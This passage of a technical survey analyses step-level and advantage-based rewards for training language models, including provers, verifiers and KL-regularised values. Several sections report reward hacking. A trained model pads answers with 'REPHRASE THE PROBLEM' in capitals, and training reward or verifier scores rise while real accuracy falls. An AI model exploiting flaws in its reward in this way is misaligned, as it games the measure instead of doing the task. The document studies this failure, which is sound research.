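Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, apply the lemma to learned step rewards. If each step's reward is its exact advantage under some policy μ, the policy that maximises the sum of these rewards also maximises the outcome reward. This holds for any μ, however weak.

They also bound the damage when a learned reward only approximates the advantage. In words, the success rate lost is at most the shortfall of the training algorithm, plus twice the number of steps times the verifier's typical error, scaled up by the square root of a coverage factor. As a formula,

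$$\text{loss} \le 2H\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon} + \varepsilon_{\text{alg}},$$

where H is the number of steps, ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward, and $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ is how far training falls short of the best policy under that reward. The coverage factor C compares any policy's visits to a prefix and step with how often they occur in the data used to measure ε. It is the largest such ratio.

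The published theorem gives the bound as 2H√C · ε and defines ε as a bound on the mean squared error. The proof bounds the average error by the square root of the mean squared error, so ε should be inside the square root. The printed formula is correct if ε means the root-mean-square error instead. With 20 steps, C = 4 and a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the correct bound is 0.80. Putting the mean squared error of 0.0001 into the printed formula would give 0.008.

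A guarantee that allows a loss of 0.80 out of a maximum of 1 is very weak. The coverage factor, C, makes it even weaker for language models. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note, in discussing a different algorithm, that when the state contains all the text so far, covering every state amounts to covering every trace. If a policy has ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible traces, and C is more than 10¹⁸ however the data are distributed. I think the theorem shows that the advantage is a sound target, but not that a verifier with small errors is safe to optimise.

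Even the exact target can fail for Q-values. In their counterexample, a policy first chooses approach B or C, then finishes it well or badly. Approach B earns 1 if finished well and 0 if finished badly, while C earns 2/3 if finished well and 1/2 if finished badly. We can read the fractions as chances of a right answer. The rollout policy μ chooses B but would finish either approach badly, so under μ, B has a value of 0 and C has a value of 1/2.

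| | B, finished well | C, finished well |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Sum of Q-values | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 |
| Sum of advantages | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A policy trained on summed Q-values picks C and loses 1/3. The sum counts the value of C twice, once when the policy chooses C and again when it finishes C. The advantage of the second step subtracts the 1/2 that C was already worth. Because μ's value at the start is 0, the summed advantages equal the true rewards.

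The guarantee depends on adding up the advantages over all steps. In the example, the advantage at the first step is 0 for B and 1/2 for C, so a policy that chose each step by that step's advantage alone would still pick C.

### The expected gradient stays the same

That dependence has an awkward consequence. Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, adjust the policy in the direction

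$$g = \mathbb{E}_{\text{traces from } \pi}\left[\sum_t G_t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

where ∇ log π points towards making the step more likely and $G_t$ is the credit it receives. Outcome training sets $G_t = R$. Suppose we instead credit each step with its own advantage and all later ones. By the telescoping identity, starting from $s_t$,

$$G_t = \sum_{u \ge t} A^{\mu}(s_u,a_u) = R - V^{\mu}(s_t).$$

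The subtracted term depends on the prefix but not on the step chosen there. Such a term is called a baseline, and it has no effect on the expected gradient:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, V^{\mu}(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = V^{\mu}(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = V^{\mu}(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The expected gradient is therefore the same as with the outcome reward alone, whether the rollout policy μ is strong, weak or identical to the base policy. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) showed the same for any value function used this way, accurate or not.

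The example prefix from the first section shows why. When the base policy finishes the solution, it succeeds 60% of the time after the useful step, 20% after the restatement and 2% after the arithmetic slip. If μ's value at that prefix is 0.70, the average credits are −0.10, −0.50 and −0.68. All three are negative, but the useful step's credit is 0.40 higher than the restatement's and 0.58 higher than the slip's, as it would be with any other baseline. Only these differences affect the expected update, because probabilities must sum to one.

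Adding the summed advantages to R with weight α, instead of replacing R, multiplies the expected gradient by 1 + α, which is equivalent to a higher learning rate. The common practice of normalizing rewards across a group of responses to the same problem removes even this effect. Each response's reward is (1 + α)R minus α times the starting value. All the responses share that starting value, so subtracting the group's average reward removes it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then removes the factor 1 + α, leaving the same result as normalizing R alone.

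These results require exact values and a complete sum. *TACO* (2026) presents a method for training models to use tools. The method adds the change in an estimated outcome between two points in a trace, then normalises within groups. The paper cites the shaping theorem to argue that the reward is sound, but acknowledges that the theorem doesn't guarantee the outcome of the whole procedure.

### Where an improvement can come from

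If advantages help reinforcement learning, they must do so by lowering variance, by adding information the verifier learned from other data, or by crediting each step with only its immediate advantage.

A good baseline lowers the gradient's variance, so fewer samples are needed for a reliable estimate. The average squared credit at a prefix has the same formula as the squared error of a verifier's score, with the baseline in place of the score. At the example prefix, it is 0.20 with no baseline, 0.16 with the ideal baseline of 0.20, and 0.52 with the value from a strong rollout policy, say 0.80. So if training sums all later advantages, a strong μ can make the gradient noisier than using the outcome reward alone. The best μ for reducing variance is close to the base policy.

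A learned verifier can also apply what it learned on one problem to others. However, if the sum is complete and ends with the true outcome, the verifier's intermediate scores are only a baseline, so this knowledge can reduce noise but can't change the expected direction of the update. It has more influence when the verifier's score replaces the outcome, for example on problems with no known answer. Training then depends on the verifier scoring finished solutions correctly, because the identity no longer prevents its errors from changing the expected direction.

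Jia, Rakhlin and Xie give a separate reason to doubt that step rewards contain extra information. They prove that, with good coverage, a learner can recover usable step rewards from data that record only the total reward for each trace, though the extra data needed grows polynomially with the number of steps. They suggest that any observed gap between process and outcome supervision probably comes from the algorithms. The coverage problem applies here too, so the result is less conclusive for long reasoning traces than for tasks where many paths lead to the same state.

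Immediate credit is the option that can change the direction of training. It sets $G_t = A^{\mu}(s_t, a_t)$ and leaves out everything that happens later. If μ is the base policy and its values are exact, the expected gradient is the same as with the outcome reward, and the gradient estimates are much less noisy. If μ is a different policy, or the values are wrong, the expected gradient changes. The base policy then learns to take steps that would be good if μ finished the solution.

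With immediate credit, Q and the advantage give the same expected gradient when used as the reward, because they differ by $V^{\mu}(s_t)$, which is again a baseline. Subtracting it can still reduce noise. The argument that Q is the wrong reward therefore applies to methods that add up step rewards, and the beam-search argument applies to comparisons between prefixes.

Setlur and colleagues use immediate credit, although their objective adds α times the sum of the step advantages under μ to the outcome reward. They draw the prefixes from the previous version of the policy and hold them fixed, so the update credits each step with $Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}$. If the prefixes changed with π, then by the performance difference lemma the added term would equal α times π's success rate minus a constant, and μ would drop out of the gradient. *PGPO* (2026) also uses one-step differences. For tasks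 with many turns, it estimates potentials from group statistics at selected "anchor" states and computes an advantage signal from the changes in potential between them.

The risk of immediate credit was known well before its use with language models. In *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) studied learning from an expert whose value function is available, and observed that optimising the full sum of the expert's advantages is as hard as the original problem, since the two objectives differ only by a constant. Earlier methods avoided this difficulty by choosing the action with the best immediate advantage. The resulting policy is optimal if the expert is optimal. Otherwise, it is at least as good as the expert but may be far from optimal.

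This happens in the two-step counterexample, where μ earns 0, the policy that follows immediate advantages earns 2/3, and the best policy earns 1. Looking two steps ahead is enough to find the best policy there. More generally, Sun, Bagnell and Boots show that if the expert's values differ from the optimal ones by ε, following the immediate advantage can lose an amount proportional to γε/(1 − γ). Looking k steps ahead limits the loss to the order of γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ). With a discount of 0.95, the factor multiplying ε is 19 for one step and about 3.4 for five.

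Generalised advantage estimation, by Schulman and colleagues, is a gradual version of the same compromise. It gives the advantage l steps later a weight of λˡ, so λ = 0 gives only immediate credit and λ = 1 gives the complete sum. In the counterexample, if the policy has learned to finish well, the first step's credit is λ for approach B and 1/2 + λ/6 for approach C, so B gets more credit when λ is above 0.6.

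Keeping the outcome reward, as Setlur and colleagues do, also limits the damage. Once the policy finishes well, their combined credit for the first step is 1 for B and 2/3 + α/2 for C, so the policy still prefers B if α is below 2/3. But if the policy still finishes badly, as μ does, B is worth 0 and C is worth 1/2, so both terms push it towards C.

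## How the choice of rollout policy changes what is measured

The identities in the previous section hold for any rollout policy μ, but the size of each step's advantage depends heavily on μ. In the worked example, the base policy π succeeds 20% of the time from the prefix, 60% after a useful step, 20% after a restatement and 2% after an arithmetic slip. Suppose a much stronger model does the rollouts instead, and succeeds 90% of the time from the same prefix, 95% after the useful step, 90% after the restatement and 85% after the slip. The table compares these two policies with two best-of-K policies, which take the best of K attempts by π.

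| Rollout policy | Value before | Useful step | Restatement | Slip | Average over π's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.20 | +0.40 | 0 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Strong policy | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.59 | +0.38 | 0 | −0.51 | −0.14 |
| Best-of-32 | 0.999 | +0.001 | 0 | −0.52 | −0.21 |

Under the strong policy, the useful step could raise the value by at most 0.10, because the value was already 0.90. The slip lowers the value only slightly, because the strong policy usually corrects it. Small advantages also take more rollouts to measure. We need about 10 rollouts from each prefix with the base policy, and about 220 with the strong one, for the useful step's advantage to be twice its standard error.

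The last column weights each advantage by the probability that π takes the step. For the strong policy, the average is slightly negative because π, the weaker solver, chooses the steps. With best-of-K, the average is also lowered because before the step the K attempts can each begin differently, but after it they must all continue from the one step that π took. The attempts restart at every prefix, so the best-of-K values aren't those of a single policy followed from one prefix to the next, and the advantages need not average to zero. The telescoping identity still holds because it requires only a fixed number for each prefix and R at the end.

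Best-of-K keeps the order of steps from the same prefix and changes only the size of the differences between their values. A small difference near a success rate p becomes K(1 − p)^(K−1) times as large. For K = 4, this factor is 3.8 at p = 0.02, 2.0 at p = 0.20 and 0.26 at p = 0.60. Best-of-4 magnifies differences where π succeeds less than about 37% of the time and shrinks them above that rate. For best-of-32, the threshold is about 11%.

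### The effective reward

Setlur and colleagues built their method around the choice of μ. Their process advantage verifier (PAV) predicts a step's advantage under a prover policy μ, and their training update gives each step the credit

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

which they call the effective reward. The first term is what outcome training already estimates, and the second is a bonus for progress with weight α.

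In reinforcement learning, choosing μ = π only multiplies the expected gradient of outcome training by 1 + α. Setlur and colleagues treat VinePPO, which estimates A^π with fresh rollouts during training, as an example of this choice. Their argument assumes exact values, so it leaves out noise reduction, the main benefit of estimating A^π well.

Setting μ = π does make a difference in beam search, because the search compares steps from different prefixes. *Rewarding Progress* used the base policy as its own prover to choose α for search, and values of α between 0.2 and 0.6 improved on Q^π alone for all three base policies. Part of the benefit in search therefore comes from rewarding the change in value, which doesn't require a separate prover.

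A prover's advantages are close to zero if it is very weak, because it fails from almost every prefix, or very strong, because it succeeds from almost every prefix. The best reasoning models tested by von Recum and colleagues recovered from inserted errors more than 99% of the time, so they would make poor provers on the problems in that test.

Setlur and colleagues tried to make strong provers useful by counting a success for less when the prover needed more steps to reach it, so that a step that saved the prover some work would still earn credit. But when they trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model this way, a 9-billion-parameter prover with the discount did worse than a 2-billion-parameter prover without it. They explain that a strong prover tends to ignore what the base policy wrote and start its own solution, so it needs about the same number of steps from any prefix.

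### What makes a prover useful

According to their main theorem, a prover helps if it separates the base policy's steps clearly and doesn't disagree with the base policy too strongly about which steps are good. For one update with a small learning rate η, exact values and α = 1, the theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in the base policy's average value:

$$\text{improvement} \ge c\,\eta\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}\big] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}A^{\pi}\big]\Big],$$

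where c is a positive constant. They call the variance "distinguishability" and the product term "alignment".

I don't think the bound is correct as published. The proof reaches the prover's average advantage under the old policy minus its average under the new one, then writes the difference the other way round. (Its last two lines also subtract the alignment term, while the theorem adds it.) We can calculate the improvement directly. The update multiplies each step's probability by exp(η(A^π + αA^μ)) and rescales, so for small η the probability changes by about η π(a|s) times the amount by which A^π + αA^μ exceeds its average. Multiplying this change by A^π and adding over steps gives the gain at a prefix:

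$$\eta\Big(\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi}\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}A^{\pi}\big]\Big).$$

The variance here is that of the base policy, and it equals the improvement that outcome training would produce without a prover. The prover contributes only through the product term.

The difference matters in the two-step counterexample from the previous section, where approach B earns 1 if finished well and 0 if finished badly, and C earns 2/3 if finished well and 1/2 if finished badly. Let π pick B or C with equal probability and finish either one well, and let μ pick B and finish it badly. The variance of A^μ over π's choices is 1/16 and the product term is −1/24. Their sum is positive, so the published bound implies that the update improves π. The direct formula gives 1/36 − 1/24, which is negative, and the update does make π worse by moving it towards C.

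A prover whose advantages vary more helps more, but only to the extent that they rise and fall with those of the base policy π. If π almost never succeeds, A^π is close to zero and even an excellent prover brings little immediate improvement. The benefit comes later, once π has learned both to take the steps the prover favours and to succeed from there.

Setlur and colleagues recommend best-of-K provers for weak base policies because the variance of A^μ grows with K² on prefixes where the base values are around 1/K or lower. By the direct formula, the prover's contribution grows only with K, since the best-of-K advantage on these prefixes is roughly K times A^π. The effective reward therefore multiplies the usual update by about 1 + αK. A best-of-K prover computed from the current policy's values gives hard prefixes larger updates but ranks steps in the same order as those values.

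They also argue that a prover weaker than the base policy can improve it. The formal version of this claim relies on the same theorem, so support for the claim has to come from experiments.

### A test with exact values

The simplest of these experiments uses no learned verifiers. A small network writes sequences of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 15, and receives a reward of 1 only if the sequence contains a hidden pattern, such as 3 6 0 3 5. The prover follows a fixed rule that gives the next token of the pattern extra weight γ whenever the latest tokens match the start of the pattern, so a larger γ makes a stronger prover. The base policy starts out imitating a weak solver with γ = 5.

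The base policy reached 100% success in under 1,000 training iterations with a γ = 10 prover and α = 1, but needed more than 10,000 with the outcome reward alone. Only provers with γ between about 8 and 15 helped. Weaker provers rarely completed the pattern even when the base policy had written part of it, and stronger ones completed it almost equally often from any prefix.

All the provers that helped were stronger than the base policy at the start of training, though the base policy later overtook them. The task also suits the method unusually well, because completing part of the pattern brings both the prover and the base policy closer to success, so a step that helps one is unlikely to hurt the other.

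### Search with Gemma models

Setlur and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B) on the MATH competition problems. In beam search, they sampled three next steps for each partial solution and used the effective reward with a best-of-4 prover to choose which to keep. They compared this with sampling complete solutions and picking one with an outcome verifier.

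| Base policy | Gain in search | Compute saved in search | Gain in RL | Training iterations saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 10 points | 5 times | 7 points | 6 times |
| 9B | 10 points | 2 times | 6 points | 5 times |
| 27B | 8 points | 1.5 times | not tested | not tested |

(The paper's text puts the compute savings in search at 5 to 10 times, while its abstract and plots have the lower figures shown here.)

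For the 2B model, best-of-4 was the best prover at every beam size, ahead of best-of-2 and best-of-32. This prover contains no knowledge that the base policy lacks. Setlur and colleagues trained a verifier to predict Q^π and converted its output with the formula 1 − (1 − Q)^K. Since the conversion preserves the order of steps from the same prefix, its benefit over Q^π must come from comparisons between prefixes. With the conversion, the search in the previous section's beam-search table keeps the improving step C at a weight of 0.51 instead of 0.6.

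They also tested whether the effective reward could predict, partway through a solution, whether the base policy would reach the right answer. It made fewer errors than Q^π at every step. If the values of Q^π were exact, this couldn't happen, because Q^π would be the probability being predicted and no other score based on the same text could do better. The result suggests that their estimates of Q^π had errors that the added term partly corrected, which may also explain some of the gain in search.

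When the provers came from different Gemma models, the 9B prover was best for the 2B base policy and the 27B prover was best for the 9B one. But for the 27B base policy, the 9B prover beat the 27B one. Setlur and colleagues take this as evidence that a weaker prover can offer a complementary signal. I put limited weight on this evidence because the losing prover came from the base policy itself, so the comparison also shows the benefit of using a different model. In addition, all the verifiers started from the 9B model, which may have made the 9B prover's values easier to learn.

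### Dividing the data budget

Training a verifier of this kind requires choosing how many complete solutions to sample as a source of prefixes and how many rollouts to run from each prefix. Setlur and colleagues compared different ratios with datasets from 64,000 to about a million examples. Sampling more solutions with fewer rollouts worked better with small budgets, while running more rollouts per prefix worked better with large ones. This fits the earlier point that a verifier can average noise over similar prefixes only once it has been trained on enough of them.

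Choosing prefixes deliberately also helped. They took wrong continuations from high-value prefixes and found the first step after which no rollout succeeded, which they call the "first pit". Training on the prefixes up to that step worked better than training on random prefixes, especially with few solutions.

The final verifiers were trained on over 300,000 prefixes for each base policy, with 20 rollouts per prefix, or about six million rollouts per policy. Half of the training samples came from prefixes with estimated values above 0.5 and half from prefixes with values below it. Like the rebalancing described earlier, this can shift the verifiers' scores away from the true success rates, which are needed both for the best-of-K formula and for subtracting one value from another.

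### Reinforcement learning with a fixed prover

For reinforcement learning, the provers were the original fine-tuned 2B and 9B models. Training with the effective reward brought the 2B model to 25.8% on MATH500 and the 9B model to 55.7%. The table gives the outcome-only runs for comparison. These scores are low by later standards, and responses were limited to 512 tokens. The 2B model trained with the effective reward also solved more of the problems that its original version had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

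Scoring every step increased the computation per iteration, but the 2B run still needed less than half as much computation as outcome training to reach the same accuracy, about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations instead of 5.9 × 10¹⁸. These figures cover only the reinforcement learning and exclude the rollouts for the verifier.

The 2B prover worked better than the 9B prover for both base policies. For the 9B base policy, this is the clearest evidence that a weaker prover can help a stronger model. For the 2B base policy, the prover was an earlier version of the same model, so π and μ were similar when training began. The theory would therefore predict little benefit at the start beyond a larger gradient, and the Adam optimiser largely cancels changes in gradient size. I suspect much of the gain came from lower noise, because a learned step score varies less than the outcome of a single attempt.

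Using a strong prover's Q-values (Q^μ) as the bonus, instead of its advantages, taught the 2B model to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and then write the whole solution in one run of capital letters. Three of the four examples in the paper end with a wrong answer. Rephrasing the problem, like any restatement, has a high Q^μ but an advantage of about zero. Using Q^π as the step reward also failed, with accuracy collapsing while the training reward kept rising.

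Setlur and colleagues attribute the benefit of A^μ over Q^μ here to lower variance, since the two bonuses have the same expected update when each step receives only its immediate credit. But noise alone is unlikely to make several runs develop the same habit of padding. Training would systematically reward padding if it summed the Q-values over steps, or if the verifier overrated the rephrased prefix.

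### Immediate credit and the optimal policy

Setlur and colleagues argue in an appendix that their bonus is a form of potential-based shaping and therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But that guarantee, like the one Jia and colleagues proved, depends on summing the advantages over a trace, whereas the effective reward includes only the immediate advantage.

Without the guarantee, an optimal step a* keeps its lead over another step a only if

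$$Q^{\pi}(s,a^{*}) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) > \alpha\,\big[A^{\mu}(s,a) - A^{\mu}(s,a^{*})\big].$$

In the two-step counterexample, this condition gives the threshold of 2/3 from the previous section. Training with a larger weight would move an already optimal policy towards the worse approach. (The direct formula for the improvement also turns negative at exactly α = 2/3.)

The Gemma experiments used α = 5 for the 2B model and α = 3 for the 9B model. With α = 5, approach C would have an effective reward of 3.17 and B would have 1. But the threshold of 2/3 is specific to the invented numbers in this example. A large α does harm only where the prover's advantage is higher for a worse step, and by enough that the weighted gap exceeds the difference in Q^π, so it does no harm if the prover and the base policy rank the steps the same way at every prefix.

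The experiments suggest that serious disagreements were uncommon on these problems. Most weights between 0.5 and 6 improved on outcome training to some degree, but the weight could be too high. Setlur and colleagues began tuning at α = 10 and lowered it until a run clearly beat outcome rewards alone, which happened at 5 for reinforcement learning and at 1 for search. Lowering α to zero towards the end of training would restore the outcome objective but remove the bonus.

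### Values that go out of date

A fixed verifier's step rewards go out of date as training improves the base policy. For instance, the verifier would still penalise the arithmetic slip by 0.18 after the base policy had learned to repair it.

In the Gemma experiments, both provers became weaker than the base policy within a few updates, yet the fixed verifiers remained useful for the whole run. Setlur and colleagues could not test a prover that changes during training, though they expected it to help more. They left open how to choose good provers for a sequence of improving policies.

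The obvious remedy is to estimate the values again. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) does this with AgentPRM, a form of policy iteration, which alternates between measuring a policy's values and improving the policy. The paper tests AgentPRM on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Each round of AgentPRM has three stages.

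1. The current policy plays many games, including repeated attempts at the same task. The label for an action is the average result of all the games that passed through the same state and took that action.
2. A verifier learns to predict these averages, which estimate Q^π for the current policy.
3. Reinforcement learning improves the policy against the verifier, with a penalty for moving too far from the policy that played the games.

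The success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds. Within each round, the success rate levelled off as the policy moved beyond the verifier's training data, and a new verifier allowed further progress.

Continuing to train against one verifier can lower the success rate. In a run with a verifier trained on 10,000 games, success peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%, while the verifier's scores kept rising. Choudhury also trained several verifiers on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge when this happened, but all of them kept rising.

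A verifier that is one round out of date can still be useful. When the first verifier chose among 16 candidate actions at each turn, the policy whose values it estimated improved from 64.9% to 67.9%, and the next policy improved from 73.9% to 84.3%. With only 134 test games, each figure has a standard error of about three or four points, but the older verifier clearly still worked for the newer policy. One possible reason is that selection requires only one good candidate among the 16, and the newer policy's candidates more often include one.

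Choudhury also tested a mixture close to the effective reward, training the verifier on

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

with α = 0.5, which is equivalent to a weight of 1 in Setlur and colleagues' version. The reference policy μ succeeded 65% of the time. Without the bonus, the learner started at 64% and dropped to 32% before recovering. With it, training was stable and the learner reached 82%, well above the reference policy. The test doesn't isolate the benefit of a different prover, because the estimate of A^μ came from 70,000 games and the estimate of Q^π from only 10,000. Choudhury attributes the stability to this difference in data.

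### Values under a random policy

A rollout policy that chooses every token uniformly at random is very weak, but its exact Q-values can be enough to find an optimal policy. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye et al., 2025) proves that always taking the action with the highest Q-value under this random policy is optimal if length is limited, transitions are deterministic, each prefix can be reached in only one way, and the reward at the end is either zero or a fixed positive amount.

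A random policy gives every possible continuation a nonzero probability, so an action's Q-value is above zero exactly when a correct ending is still reachable after it. If the problem can be solved, the action with the highest Q-value therefore keeps a correct ending reachable. The same holds at every later prefix, so choosing the highest-valued action at each step produces a correct trace.

He et al. illustrate this with sequences of three letters from A to D, where only ACD, BDC, CAB and DBA earn a reward. Under the random policy, the value is 1/16 at the start and stays at 1/16 after any first letter. After A, it rises to 1/4 if the next letter is C and falls to 0 otherwise. Choosing a letter with the highest value at each step always produces a correct sequence, even though the random policy produces one in only 1 of 16 attempts on average.

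The proof holds for any policy μ that gives every possible step some probability, including an ordinary language model, and not just for a uniform random policy. This doesn't conflict with the two-step counterexample, where following immediate advantages led to the worse approach, because μ never finished an approach well there and the approaches had different rewards even when finished well. When every correct ending earns the same reward and μ has some chance of reaching all of them, a step that can still lead to a correct ending is as good as any other step.

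Exact values under a uniform policy cannot be computed in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, random text almost never contains a right answer, so nearly all rollouts would fail. A policy that maximized these values would also usually write the accepted answer at once, with no working, because random tokens are most likely to complete a correct answer when little remains to be written.

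The practical algorithm, ROVER, therefore works differently. It samples responses from the current model instead of the random policy, and gives each token its response's reward minus the group average. It has no separate verifier, and defines

$$Q(s,a) = \rho\,\big(\log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\big),$$

where π_θ is the model in training, π_old is the version that wrote the responses, and ρ is a temperature, set to 1. The target for each token's Q is its reward plus the average Q over all possible next tokens, each with equal weight. This average is the only part that comes from the uniform policy.

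At the start of each round, the two versions of the model are identical and every Q is zero, so the first update is ordinary outcome training, with the same credit for every token in a response. The average over next tokens matters only once the model differs from its old version. It falls when the model gives less probability to the many unlikely tokens, so it may work mainly as a penalty on narrowing the range of outputs. This reading fits an ablation by He and colleagues, in which removing the average caused a collapse in both the variety of the model's outputs and its chance of solving a problem within many attempts.

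With Qwen3-8B-Base, ROVER still averaged 48.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the best of four standard methods. On three sets of hard competition problems, it scored 8.2 points higher than the best alternative with one attempt per problem, and 16.8 points higher with 256 attempts. The average gain with the 4-billion-parameter model was only 1.2 points. Training used only mathematics problems, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. The theorem's assumptions may also fail when a model calls tools or receives feedback partway through a response.

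## Step values obtained from model probabilities without rollouts

Step values may also come from a language model's own probabilities. If training has made a model better at mathematics, the steps it now takes more often are probably the useful ones. For one common training objective, the logarithm of the ratio between a step's new and old probabilities is exactly proportional to an advantage, and it can be calculated without rollouts.

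### The value under a KL penalty

Developers often penalise a model during reinforcement learning for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the text that π writes. From a prefix s, the policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s)}\right],$$

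where y is the rest of the trace. To find the best policy, let

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R(y)/\beta}\big].$$

Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z(s) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π\* is the best policy. The most it can achieve is

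$$V_{\beta}(s) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R(y)/\beta}\big].$$

This is the KL-regularised value. If the reference policy succeeds from s with probability p, it equals β log(1 − p + p e^{1/β}). For large β it approaches p, the ordinary value under the reference policy. For small β it approaches the best outcome the reference policy can reach, which is 1 whenever p is above zero. The example prefix, with p = 0.20, gives these figures:

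| β | Success rate of π\* | Penalty paid | KL-regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

(Rounding accounts for the small discrepancy in the middle row.)

### A log-ratio is an advantage

The probability that π\* takes step a is the total probability of all the traces that begin with a:

$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{Z\big((s,a)\big)}{Z(s)}.$$

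Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = V_{\beta}\big((s,a)\big) - V_{\beta}(s).$$

The right-hand side is the change in the regularised value, so the left-hand side is an advantage, with the reference policy as the rollout policy. Anyone with both π\* and π_ref can score every step of a trace by running each model over it once.

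In the worked example, the reference policy succeeds 60% of the time after the useful step, 20% after the restatement and 2% after the slip.

| | Useful step | Restatement | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in value, β = 10 | +0.40 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Change in value, β = 1 | +0.41 | 0 | −0.26 |
| Change in value, β = 0.1 | +0.11 | 0 | −0.23 |
| Probability under π_ref | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Probability under π\*, β = 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

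The last row matches the share of successful traces that went through each step. For small β, π\* is essentially the reference policy with its failures removed, and the probability ratio for a step approaches the ordinary value after the step divided by the ordinary value before it (3 for the useful step and 0.1 for the slip).

Over a whole trace the changes telescope as before, so β times the log-ratio of the full trace equals R − V_β(s₀).

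Since π\* is unavailable, the methods below either estimate V_β another way or train a model and treat it as π\*.

### Regularised labels from rollouts

*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes the first route with a method called ER-PRM. The method samples 15 solutions per problem and 16 continuations per step, so it needs as many rollouts as ordinary Monte Carlo labelling. It then labels each step with β times the log of the average of e^{R/β}, where 1/β is the paper's η. Its advantage is that the labels estimate the value of the KL-regularised problem that developers solve, using only the reference policy's continuations.

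With a 0/1 reward, the regularised label depends only on the share of rollouts that succeed, so it ranks prefixes in the same order as the soft label but spaces their values differently. If one rollout in 16 succeeds, the soft label is 0.06. The regularised label is 0.17 at β = 0.5, the setting for data from a Mistral model, and 0.72, close to a hard label, at β = 0.1, the setting for data from a DeepSeek model.

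A small β also biases the labels. If the true success rate is 0.05 and β = 0.1, the regularised value is 0.70, but all 16 rollouts fail 44% of the time, so the average label is only about 0.42. More rollouts would remove this bias.

If the continuations come from π\* instead, the same value is −β log of the average of e^{−R/β}, which is a pessimistic average. A developer who keeps labelling with the policy as it improves would therefore have to move gradually from the optimistic formula to this one.

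In best-of-N selection, ER-PRM improved on other step verifiers by about 1% on GSM8K and 2–3% on MATH. Its β came from a search over seven settings. Because the labels contain no extra information, the gain presumably comes from spacing the label values in a way that suits the loss or the rule of scoring a solution by its lowest step.

### Preference training as value learning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. Writing $y^{w}$ for the preferred response and $y^{l}$ for the other, its loss is

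$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y^{w})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{w})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y^{l})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{l})}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The original derivation treated a whole response as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same loss with single tokens as actions. The total reward of a response equals its summed log-ratios plus the starting value, and the starting value cancels because both responses answer the same prompt.

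Each token's log-ratio then equals its reward plus the change in V_β. This is potential-based shaping, so using the log-ratios as rewards gives the same optimal policy as the original reward. Rafailov and colleagues showed that it also gives the same preferences between responses, and concluded that DPO can represent any token-level reward up to shaping.

The evidence that DPO finds the right tokens was limited. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts and coloured each token by its log-ratio. In an edited summary of a post about a job offer, the colours highlighted two errors, an inflated salary and the words "management position". They described this test as qualitative.

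Their search experiment was more systematic. If log-ratios are advantages, then searching for the most likely text under the trained model is guided by values. Beam search with five beams raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, as one would expect from a search that exploits errors in a learned reward.

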